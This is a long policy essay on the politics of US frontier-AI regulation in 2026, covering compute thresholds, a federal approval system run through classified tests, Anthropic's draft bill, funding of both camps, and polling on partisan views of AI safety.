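A $500 million revenue threshold addresses most of the objection about fixed costs, but duties can still spread to small companies. A legislature can lower the threshold later, and a bank buying software from a start-up may demand the same documents it gets from a large supplier.

Legislators can also move duties from the companies that develop models to those that use them in products. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed said they feared this. The shift would spare a handful of developers and burden thousands of smaller businesses that build on their models, so a libertarian worried about start-ups has a reason to want the duties placed on the developers.

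Open-weight models create a different problem because a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). SB 1047's shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer still controlled, but the developer would also have had to consider what strangers might do with the other copies. A law that required continuous monitoring or recall would be easy for Anthropic to obey and impossible for a company releasing open weights, regardless of either company's revenue. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by requiring publication and reporting. The federal government may find it harder to go further, since *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) argues that recent rulings leave it only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

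Better training methods are also making the compute threshold out of date. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) added that this figure includes the later stages of training, and called it bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A commenter noted that the company's most powerful models may still have used more.

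Some of the most capable models therefore seem to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still count as a large frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold. But according to CalMatters' summary of the bill, the framework it must publish applies to its frontier models, so the company could leave out its other models.

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model trained with about 7 × 10^25 operations in 2026 could match one that took 2 × 10^26 in 2025. The newer model would fall below the threshold of 10^26 but be just as able to help someone make a weapon. Cheaper chips, by contrast, let smaller companies afford to cross the threshold. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2028. Under SB 53, a small company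 that crossed the threshold this way would have only the lighter duties until its revenue grew.

As methods improve, a law with a compute threshold covers fewer models. This weakens the libertarian objection to the threshold, because the law burdens fewer companies, but it strengthens Newsom's objection, because the law misses more of the danger.

Legislators could look for a better measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set voluntary limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Better training methods lower the loss, so such a limit would still cover an efficiently trained model. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

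A law could also drop the compute test for companies that earn more than $500 million from general-purpose AI, and require them to report on all their leading models. This would be simple to apply and would spare start-ups, but a small company with a dangerous model would still be exempt from this requirement. Only a test of what a model can do would cover that company, and someone would have to design the test and judge the result.

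### Approval without a licensing law

The Trump administration chose to test what models can do, but it kept the threshold secret. Under *Executive Order 14409*, which the president signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their cyberattack abilities. The order set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

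Section 3(c) states that this part of the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security argued that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create one lawfully. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's employees, so the company switched both models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later after a review of national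 security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

OpenAI was more careful. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to officials. Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, called the limit "bad news" when he announced it. The administration approved a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls these steps "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view in June.

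There may have been good reasons for the action against Anthropic. The company had announced in April that Mythos was extremely good at hacking, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done something similar. But nobody outside the government could check whether the action was justified. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and declined to publish it. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approval system "almost vibes-based". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation.

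The delays fell on two of the largest developers, so they did not protect those companies from start-ups. But secret rules could favour large companies later. OpenAI employs people in Washington who can ask officials what they want, while a start-up whose model reached the threshold for the first time would have to guess. A company with a single product might also not survive 18 days without selling it.

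A president can also use secret approval to favour friends, whatever their size. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who approves one company's model while holding back a competitor's, or who gives one party's national committee early access and refuses the other. There is no evidence that either has happened. California's and New York's laws are much harder to abuse in this way because they have published thresholds and give no official a veto over a model's release. The federal approval process is the closest thing to the licensing that libertarians feared, although the administration said it was not licensing anything.

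### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define which risks a company must assess, but doesn't require the danger to be imminent.

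Independent evaluators would have examined the laboratories and reported any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A laboratory could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But evaluators would not have needed a licence or had to meet any official standard, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". A laboratory could then seek a better result by hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year, without breaking the rule on payment.

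Commerce would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have given no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. The court would have had to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

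The draft would also have preempted, or overridden, state laws on the same subject, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. State courts and legislatures could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stricter rule would have needed another act of Congress.

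Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July. Their bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it would license the evaluators. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft was worse overall, though better on protecting models against theft and on AI systems that do AI research.

In this case, a leading AI company lobbied for its own, light version of a safety law, which fits the fears of Wei and colleagues' interviewees much better than it fits Marc Andreessen's cartel theory. If Congress had passed the leaked text, the result could have matched two examples of capture in their study: a poor federal law that overrides state laws, and auditors who grow too close to the companies they audit.

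The June shutdown explains some of the draft better than greed does. After it, the company would naturally want narrow criteria and review by a judge, and so would most libertarians. The Center for American Progress also wants courts to review any restriction, but it would let the government restrict a model temporarily. That seems the better balance. Officials could stop a model immediately for a short, fixed period, but they would have to publish their reasons and then convince a judge who considered both the danger of release and the harm from delay.

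Safety advocates have also made weaker charges of capture. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that prominent safety groups rejected an earlier federal draft as industry capture because it included preemption. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that did not discuss what the draft would do for safety. The industry has long wanted preemption, but a federal law that overrides state laws could still protect people better if its own rules were strong enough.

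Anthropic defended its draft as "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

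## Who spread the message and who paid

Opponents and supporters of AI safety each suspect the other side of being paid for its opinions. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some safety advocates were secretly serving their own interests or those of billionaires. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). Eleven months later, a critic of the AI companies tried to show that the hostility to AI safety was organised.

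### Johnston's study of the September backlash

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X attacking people who warn about AI, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, the non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

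Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but each became much more common after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. His thread had 173 million views when Johnston published on 25 September. Johnston thought Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown had also contributed, and that it probably explained the sudden interest in METR.

Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. Johnston named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two campaign groups: Leading the Future, which the firm's founders help fund, and Innovation Council Action, which has Sacks's blessing. He also named Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors, and *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu,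 2026) calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley an unlikely marriage of convenience that has proved durable.

But Johnston also found prolific critics whom he could not link to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype and so is unlikely to have been recruited for a campaign on behalf of AI companies' investors.

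The study has a selection problem because Johnston chose the accounts for promoting the attacks he wanted to measure. Suppose 1,000 people each attack AI safety once over ten weeks, at a steady 100 a week. A researcher who picks the 100 people who did so in the sixth week and graphs their posts will see a steep peak that week, even though the weekly total never changed. Attacks on AI safety almost certainly increased that September, but we can't tell from these accounts by how much.

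Johnston also had no comparison group. People who invest in AI or work on AI policy post about it more than most people do, so they would be prominent in almost any argument about it. To show that industry ties were unusually common among the critics, he would have needed to count the ties of accounts that defended AI safety too. Keyword searches cause smaller errors, since they can miss attacks phrased in unexpected words or pick up posts that quote an attack to reject it.

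Johnston takes a side in this dispute as the founder of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it sees as careless conduct by AI companies. He accepts, though, that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism too.

The timing has an innocent explanation. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), written two days after Coxon's announcement, compared public opinion to ground that had been drying out all year. Earlier resignations by AI researchers over safety had attracted little notice, but by September people had read about the break-in at Hugging Face. Coxon did not know how widely his warning would spread, and the replies to it could have spread without a plan too. The Daily Wire soon objected that Coxon wanted governments to regulate AI at home and abroad, an objection a conservative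 outlet would make without being paid.

Some critics were continuing older quarrels. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) extended the group's long campaign against what it calls the "censorship industry", the researchers and officials who worked on disinformation. It pointed to an AI safety researcher, formerly a fellow at the German Marshall Fund, a foreign-policy think tank, who had called for special restrictions on Trump's speech. That history is relevant to decisions about political speech but has little bearing on tests for weapons risks.

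The charge of a hidden network predates the September criticism. Curtis (2026) made it in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* in July, almost seven weeks before Coxon resigned.

### The administration's memes

The government took part in the campaign openly. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor that the administration was using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Semafor reproduced one example from @DoWCTO, the account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who is also the under secretary who called the movement's ideology dystopian. According to Johnston, the White House then reposted the account's slogan about Americanism, so the Pentagon and the White House were deliberately spreading the same message.

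Forlini reports that the administration worried a slowdown could help China and bring down the American stock market, which AI shares had pushed up. A president has his own reasons to avoid a crash just before midterm elections, so the administration was not necessarily doing investors a favour.

The anti-EA memo that circulated in the White House came too late to have started the campaign. Curi and Caputo date it to the week of 21 September, a week after Trump called the danger a hoax. But it shows that at least one political adviser was working to strengthen a case the president had already made in public.

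### Influencers and tracking links

In January 2026, Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* described suspiciously similar posts from more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale. The posts attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Their similar wording suggests a shared script, but it doesn't show whether anyone paid the influencers. There is better evidence of payment for other posts.

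*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which Philip Dowdell wrote that November for Model Republic, the site that also publishes Johnston, examined the links in influencers' posts instead of the wording. Clicking one of these links sends the reader's browser through an address called mycreator.studio, which records the influencer and campaign that sent her, and then on to the article. The redirect happens too fast for her to notice. Many of the links also carry the tag "urban_legend". Urban Legend is a marketing company whose terms promise influencers a fee for each "conversion", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also invited her followers to become paid influencers and gave them a link to join.

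Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links. Most were unrelated to AI, but at least two dozen campaigns were about it, and more than 80 influencers were probably paid to promote those campaigns. The campaigns most often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the administration's policy on selling chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Some of the articles were probably paid for as well, since the website Trending Politics had labelled four of its five as sponsored.

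The links are much stronger evidence of payment than timing is, because people who post out of conviction don't need a code that counts clicks. But the links rarely identify the client. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a non-profit connected to Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Several campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior adviser at Innovation Council Action. Others helped Nvidia, but that does not prove Nvidia paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

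The campaigns also don't seem to have had a single organiser. Some attacked OpenAI while OpenAI's president was helping to fund a group that apparently used the same marketing company. Several clients with overlapping interests would explain this better. Payments to these influencers do not show that anyone paid the accounts in Johnston's September study.

### The donors behind AI safety

Critics of AI safety work can also point to who funds it. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

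In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw legislators' attention towards distant catastrophes and licensing rules that suited the leading AI laboratories, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

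Outside groups have paid for scientific fellows in Congress since the 1970s because legislators have few experts on their own staff. Members can ignore a fellow's advice, but a donor who helps choose the experts can influence that advice without telling them what to say. If most of the people in a Senate office who understand AI came through one programme, the senator may never hear a well-informed case against that programme's assumptions.

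Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, estimated in December 2023 that effective altruists had given half a billion dollars to work on existential risk from AI, and argued that this money had inflated the field. The funding explains why there are so many organisations, but it doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, who was already famous, began to warn about AI.

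Safety advocates also plan their publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area that April on how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, was on a panel of people experienced in explaining this to the public.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) makes the most detailed recent charge of coordination. It appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and focuses on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of the leading American laboratories asked the government to slow the automated development of AI.

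Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, is the lawyer whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017. Wang found that Hedley had used the effective altruists' online forum since 2015, spoken at one of their conferences in 2016 and later been a director at Longview, which had received money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, donated to a campaign group that gets most of its money, indirectly, from Anthropic.

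These connections are real and relevant to readers of the letter, but some are rather loose. Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed. Wang also counts Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, although the institute exists to promote technological progress.

Wang's argument has much the same weakness as Johnston's. People who have worried about AI for a decade are the most likely to help with such a letter, so their biographies can't show whether they had planned a campaign before the Hugging Face break-in or reacted to it. Messages or drafts from before the break-in could show that. The 1,300 employees are also hard to see as tools of the organisers, because they were asking the government to slow down their own employers.

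Wang also notes that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Anthropic was Lieu's second-largest source of campaign contributions and Obernolte's largest. But Anthropic later drafted a rival to Obernolte's bill, so the company presumably had not dictated his.

### Campaign money in 2026

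Much of the election money is easier to trace because super PACs must name their donors. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. But a non-profit can give to a super PAC without naming its own donors, so people call such gifts "dark money".

Gage counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November 2026. The tech right spent $27.9 million of that, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. The table also draws on Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

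| Group | What it wants | Main backers | Money reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | One light federal law in place of state laws | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25m each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25m), the investor Ron Conway | $28.4m spent by mid-October |
| Public First and affiliates | Binding safety rules for the leading laboratories | Anthropic ($40m), Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | $3m given to a group backing Scott Wiener, in October |
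| Guardrails Alliance (populist) | To make AI companies' money toxic in politics | AI workers, unions of teachers and professors | $1.2m spent against Leading the Future's candidates by mid-October |
| Tomorrow Together (populist) | To make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry | Democratic donors | $4m in spending announced in October |

Hashim and Irwin's spending total for Leading the Future alone by mid-October is higher than Gage's total for the whole tech right three weeks later. The two sources probably count different kinds of spending.

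Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, then lost some of its backers. It reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. Conway regretted donating, according to a senior member of his staff, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Gage still lists $25 million from the Brockmans, so the withdrawn money was probably an additional donation. The group had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. It also spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, even though its money was meant to discourage regulation.

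Transformer reported that Innovation Council Action planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans. The tech right's super PACs together spent far less.

Sacks is right that Anthropic pays for political influence on a large scale. Its $40 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit, is the largest single gift in the table. Anthropic's employees also fund a separate committee, AnthroPAC. The company had announced the $40 million gift, but a voter who saw an advertisement from one of Public First's affiliates might not have known that an AI company had helped pay for it.

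The campaign tracker that Gage uses counts both the populist groups and Public First as "pro-safety", which makes them look more united than they are. Public First depends on AI money, which Guardrails Alliance wants to turn into a political liability.

These totals also leave out much of the money spent on spreading a message. Super PACs report what they spend for or against candidates, but when a non-profit pays influencers to call a company "woke", that doesn't count as campaign spending, and neither do grants for research, fellowships and conferences. The industry's opponents spent more on the candidates, but these figures don't show which side spent more on shaping opinion.

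### What funding can show about a claim

Donors can change which opinions the public hears even if nobody lies. Suppose 100 researchers study whether AI could escape human control, and half conclude that the danger is serious while half conclude that it isn't. A foundation that worries about AI funds 40 of the worried researchers and 10 of the others. Reporters who call the funded researchers will find that 80% are worried, although the field is evenly divided and every researcher is sincere. An investor who funded 40 of the unworried researchers and 10 of the worried ones would create the opposite impression.

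Funding is therefore a good reason to distrust a count of the experts who signed a letter or the accounts that attacked it, but a much weaker reason to distrust an argument that readers can check themselves. If critics say that a company's model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, another laboratory can repeat the test. If the result holds up when the critics' opponents pay for the work, readers no longer have to rely on the critics' honesty.

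Funding matters most when nobody else can repeat the work. An evaluator such as METR may test a model before release, inside the company that built it and under an agreement to keep some details private. Outsiders then have to rely on the evaluator's judgment, so George Rasley's complaint about METR's closeness to Anthropic deserves an answer.

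## How far voters and legislators took up the message

In September 2026, President Trump and several of his officials were telling Americans that AI safety was a hoax or a dangerous ideology. Political scientists disagree about how voters respond to such messages. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued in *Issue Evolution* (1989) that party leaders took new positions on race after 1964 and voters followed them. Kyle Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, thinks voters contribute at least as much to such changes as leaders do. In his account, leaders make their differences clear, and people who already hold consistent opinions then move to the party that shares them.

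If voters follow leaders, Republicans should have become less interested in AI safety after Trump's remarks. If voters instead choose the party that matches their views, Republicans who worried about AI would keep worrying, and some might eventually change parties, but that would take several elections.

### What officials thought before the argument began

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe a survey they emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. Only 129 legislative offices took part, a response rate of about 2%, though they came from 44 states.

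Among legislators, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that its benefits were tremendous and its risks easy to address. About two-thirds of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to oversee AI. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI expertise.

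The survey is better evidence of where the parties disagree than of where they agree. It included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and with groups that small, a gap of up to about 18 points could arise by chance. Jacobson and colleagues could therefore have missed a real ten-point difference over whether to regulate immediately, but the gaps over formal regulation and government expertise are too large to dismiss as chance. Legislators who answered the emailed survey were also probably more interested in AI policy than those who did not.

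Larger surveys of local officials found a similar pattern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share of Republicans who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, while the share of Democrats rose from 75% to 84%. This halved the gap between the parties, from 32 points to 16. Democratic and Republican officials differed less over what AI would do than over what the government should do about it.

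The second survey took place in May and June 2023, the same weeks as Sam Altman's testimony, the extinction statement and Marc Andreessen's essay against regulation. Republican officials were moving towards regulation when libertarians and accelerationists began making their case to the public.

### What set the parties against each other

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022, to see when legislators relied on party loyalty. They identified four "partisan triggers": how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue seems to belong to.

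| Trigger | Kept the parties together | Set them against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Secrecy, loss of privacy | Racial bias |
| Policy tool | Telling people that AI is in use and asking their consent | Reporting duties, formal regulation |
| People taking part | Academics, industries that AI threatens | Business groups facing civil rights groups |
| Area of policy | Government use of technology | Insurance, criminal justice |

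Idaho's 2019 law covered software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. In committee, one legislator denied that the alleged racial bias existed, and a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers called it "a theoretical potential problem", less urgent than a bail system that was unfair to the poor. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed his argument. He said the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each fact about a defendant, and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box".

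The committee narrowly approved the bill. Its supporters then removed the requirement about bias but kept one that let the public inspect the software's documents, even those a company considered trade secrets. Idaho's legislature passed this version unanimously. Without the bias requirement, the final law would let a citizen discover that a tool was biased but would not stop a court from using it.

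The law also had a bootlegger, Bruce Yandle's term for a supporter of regulation who stands to profit from it. The American Bail Coalition, which helped draft the law, represents companies that insure bail bonds and lose business when software leads judges to release people without bail. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union, which had no such interest, testified about harm that an algorithm had done in Idaho's Medicaid programme. Jacobson and colleagues think that industries threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation, because Republicans give more weight than Democrats to what businesses say.

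In 2021, Colorado's legislature directly considered racial bias in a bill that required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. Its opponents included ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

A year later the same state passed a law on facial recognition with some Republican support, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. This law was stricter, because it stopped police and schools from buying more of the technology until the state had written rules. But racial bias was only one of several problems under discussion. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of restrictions, and the only opponents who testified were a trade association and a representative of Clearview AI, a young company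 with little lobbying experience.

Comparing Colorado's two laws is more useful than comparing Idaho with Colorado. Idaho's bill had a Republican sponsor in a Republican-dominated legislature, so a party-line split was never very likely there. The comparison within Colorado avoids that problem, but the two laws differed in several ways. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that passed, so they missed any that partisan conflict had killed.

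"Subsystem shopping", the tactic that worked in Idaho, means placing a new issue in whichever existing policy area offers the least partisan conflict. Opponents of a policy can do the reverse and place it in an area with more partisan conflict. None of the four laws dealt with biological weapons or loss of control, so AI safety in the catastrophic sense had no settled place in state politics in 2022. Andreessen placed it beside ESG and content moderation in 2023, and Trump's officials later placed it beside diversity policy, all issues on which Republicans had already taken sides.

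Early agreement between the parties may also have been shallower than it looked. In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some Republicans support mild rules to prevent strict ones, while some Democrats support them as a first step towards strict ones.

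### What each side read in the news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and classify the harms described in news articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers' American sample contained 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, which they grouped by political leaning using a fact-checking website's ratings.

Right-leaning outlets wrote about deliberate misuse of AI in 43% of their articles, compared with 36% for left-leaning outlets, and about discrimination and offensive content in 36%, compared with 25%. The two groups worried about different victims. Right-leaning outlets warned that officials would "make AI woke" or that chatbots would favour left-wing sources. Left-leaning outlets feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories, and described mortgage software that turned down applicants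 of colour.

Allaham and colleagues noticed no such partisan language in articles about AI systems failing or escaping control. In these articles, left-leaning outlets tended to stress that chatbots were unreliable, while right-leaning outlets wrote about the "loss of control over human civilization". Until late 2024, then, a reader of conservative news could find extinction treated as a serious possibility in the same publication that complained about woke chatbots.

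The sample includes only about 460 articles from outlets in the most conservative group, leaves out anything behind a paywall, and ends before Trump returned to office. It can therefore show that conservative media had not yet linked the two subjects, but not what those outlets told their readers in September 2026.

### Republican voters after September 2026

Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives the results of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters that began the next day. When asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. Among Democrats, 80% chose safety.

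Three weeks later, in an early October poll described in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 61% of Republicans still wanted more regulation of AI. So did 74% of Democrats and 56% of independents.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 77% | 73% |
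| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator Research, October | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | *Trump and AI*, September | 4% | 32% | 77% |

Party loyalty affects what people think of Trump's AI policy much more than what they want from AI policy. Even so, 42% of Republicans were unsure what they thought of his handling of AI, and Republicans were far less enthusiastic about it than about his presidency. If a cue from political elites had already reached them, more Republicans would probably have had an opinion.

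Support for more regulation among all Americans rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026, which makes a large Republican decline unlikely. If Democrats and Republicans each make up 45% of the public and independents did not change their minds, a five-point fall in Republican support to 61% would have required Democratic support to rise by about 18 points. Republican support would then have been ten points higher than Democratic support in December 2025, which no other evidence suggests. Support could still have risen during the summer and fallen by a smaller amount in September without these two polls showing it.

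Other surveys had similar results. In July, two months before Trump's remarks, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of developers' systems. By early October, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The word "bipartisan" probably helped, since it reassures people in each party that the other will not run the agency. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

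The parties moved apart when a question mentioned a tradeoff. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a mid-September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if doing so might make it fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China and other countries. Trump has made the argument about China for much longer than he has called AI risk a hoax, and the China argument seems to have persuaded more people.

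Adults who rated each goal separately put human control of AI ahead of competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in a September AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The same poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

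These results are good evidence that Republican voters had not come to see AI safety as the other side's cause, but weaker evidence that they would support a particular law. Respondents could endorse "more regulation" without considering the costs, sponsors and opponents that a real bill has. State legislators had also agreed that AI was risky and then divided over who should act. The word "safety" is vague enough that one Republican may have been thinking of biological weapons and another of a chatbot talking to her son. A few weeks is also a short time for a cue to change opinions, since most people need to hear one repeatedly.

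### How much the issue matters to voters

In 2026, the salience of AI (how much the issue mattered to voters) changed far more than voters' opinions about it. A voter can want strict rules for AI without ever considering them when she votes.

Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, while support for regulation rose by six points over the same ten months. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%) and jobs (44%).

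Much of the increase came after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Trump's reply to the warnings about AI. Trump's attacks may have helped publicise a danger he was dismissing, though the polls do not show how much of the effect came from his attacks and how much from the warnings.

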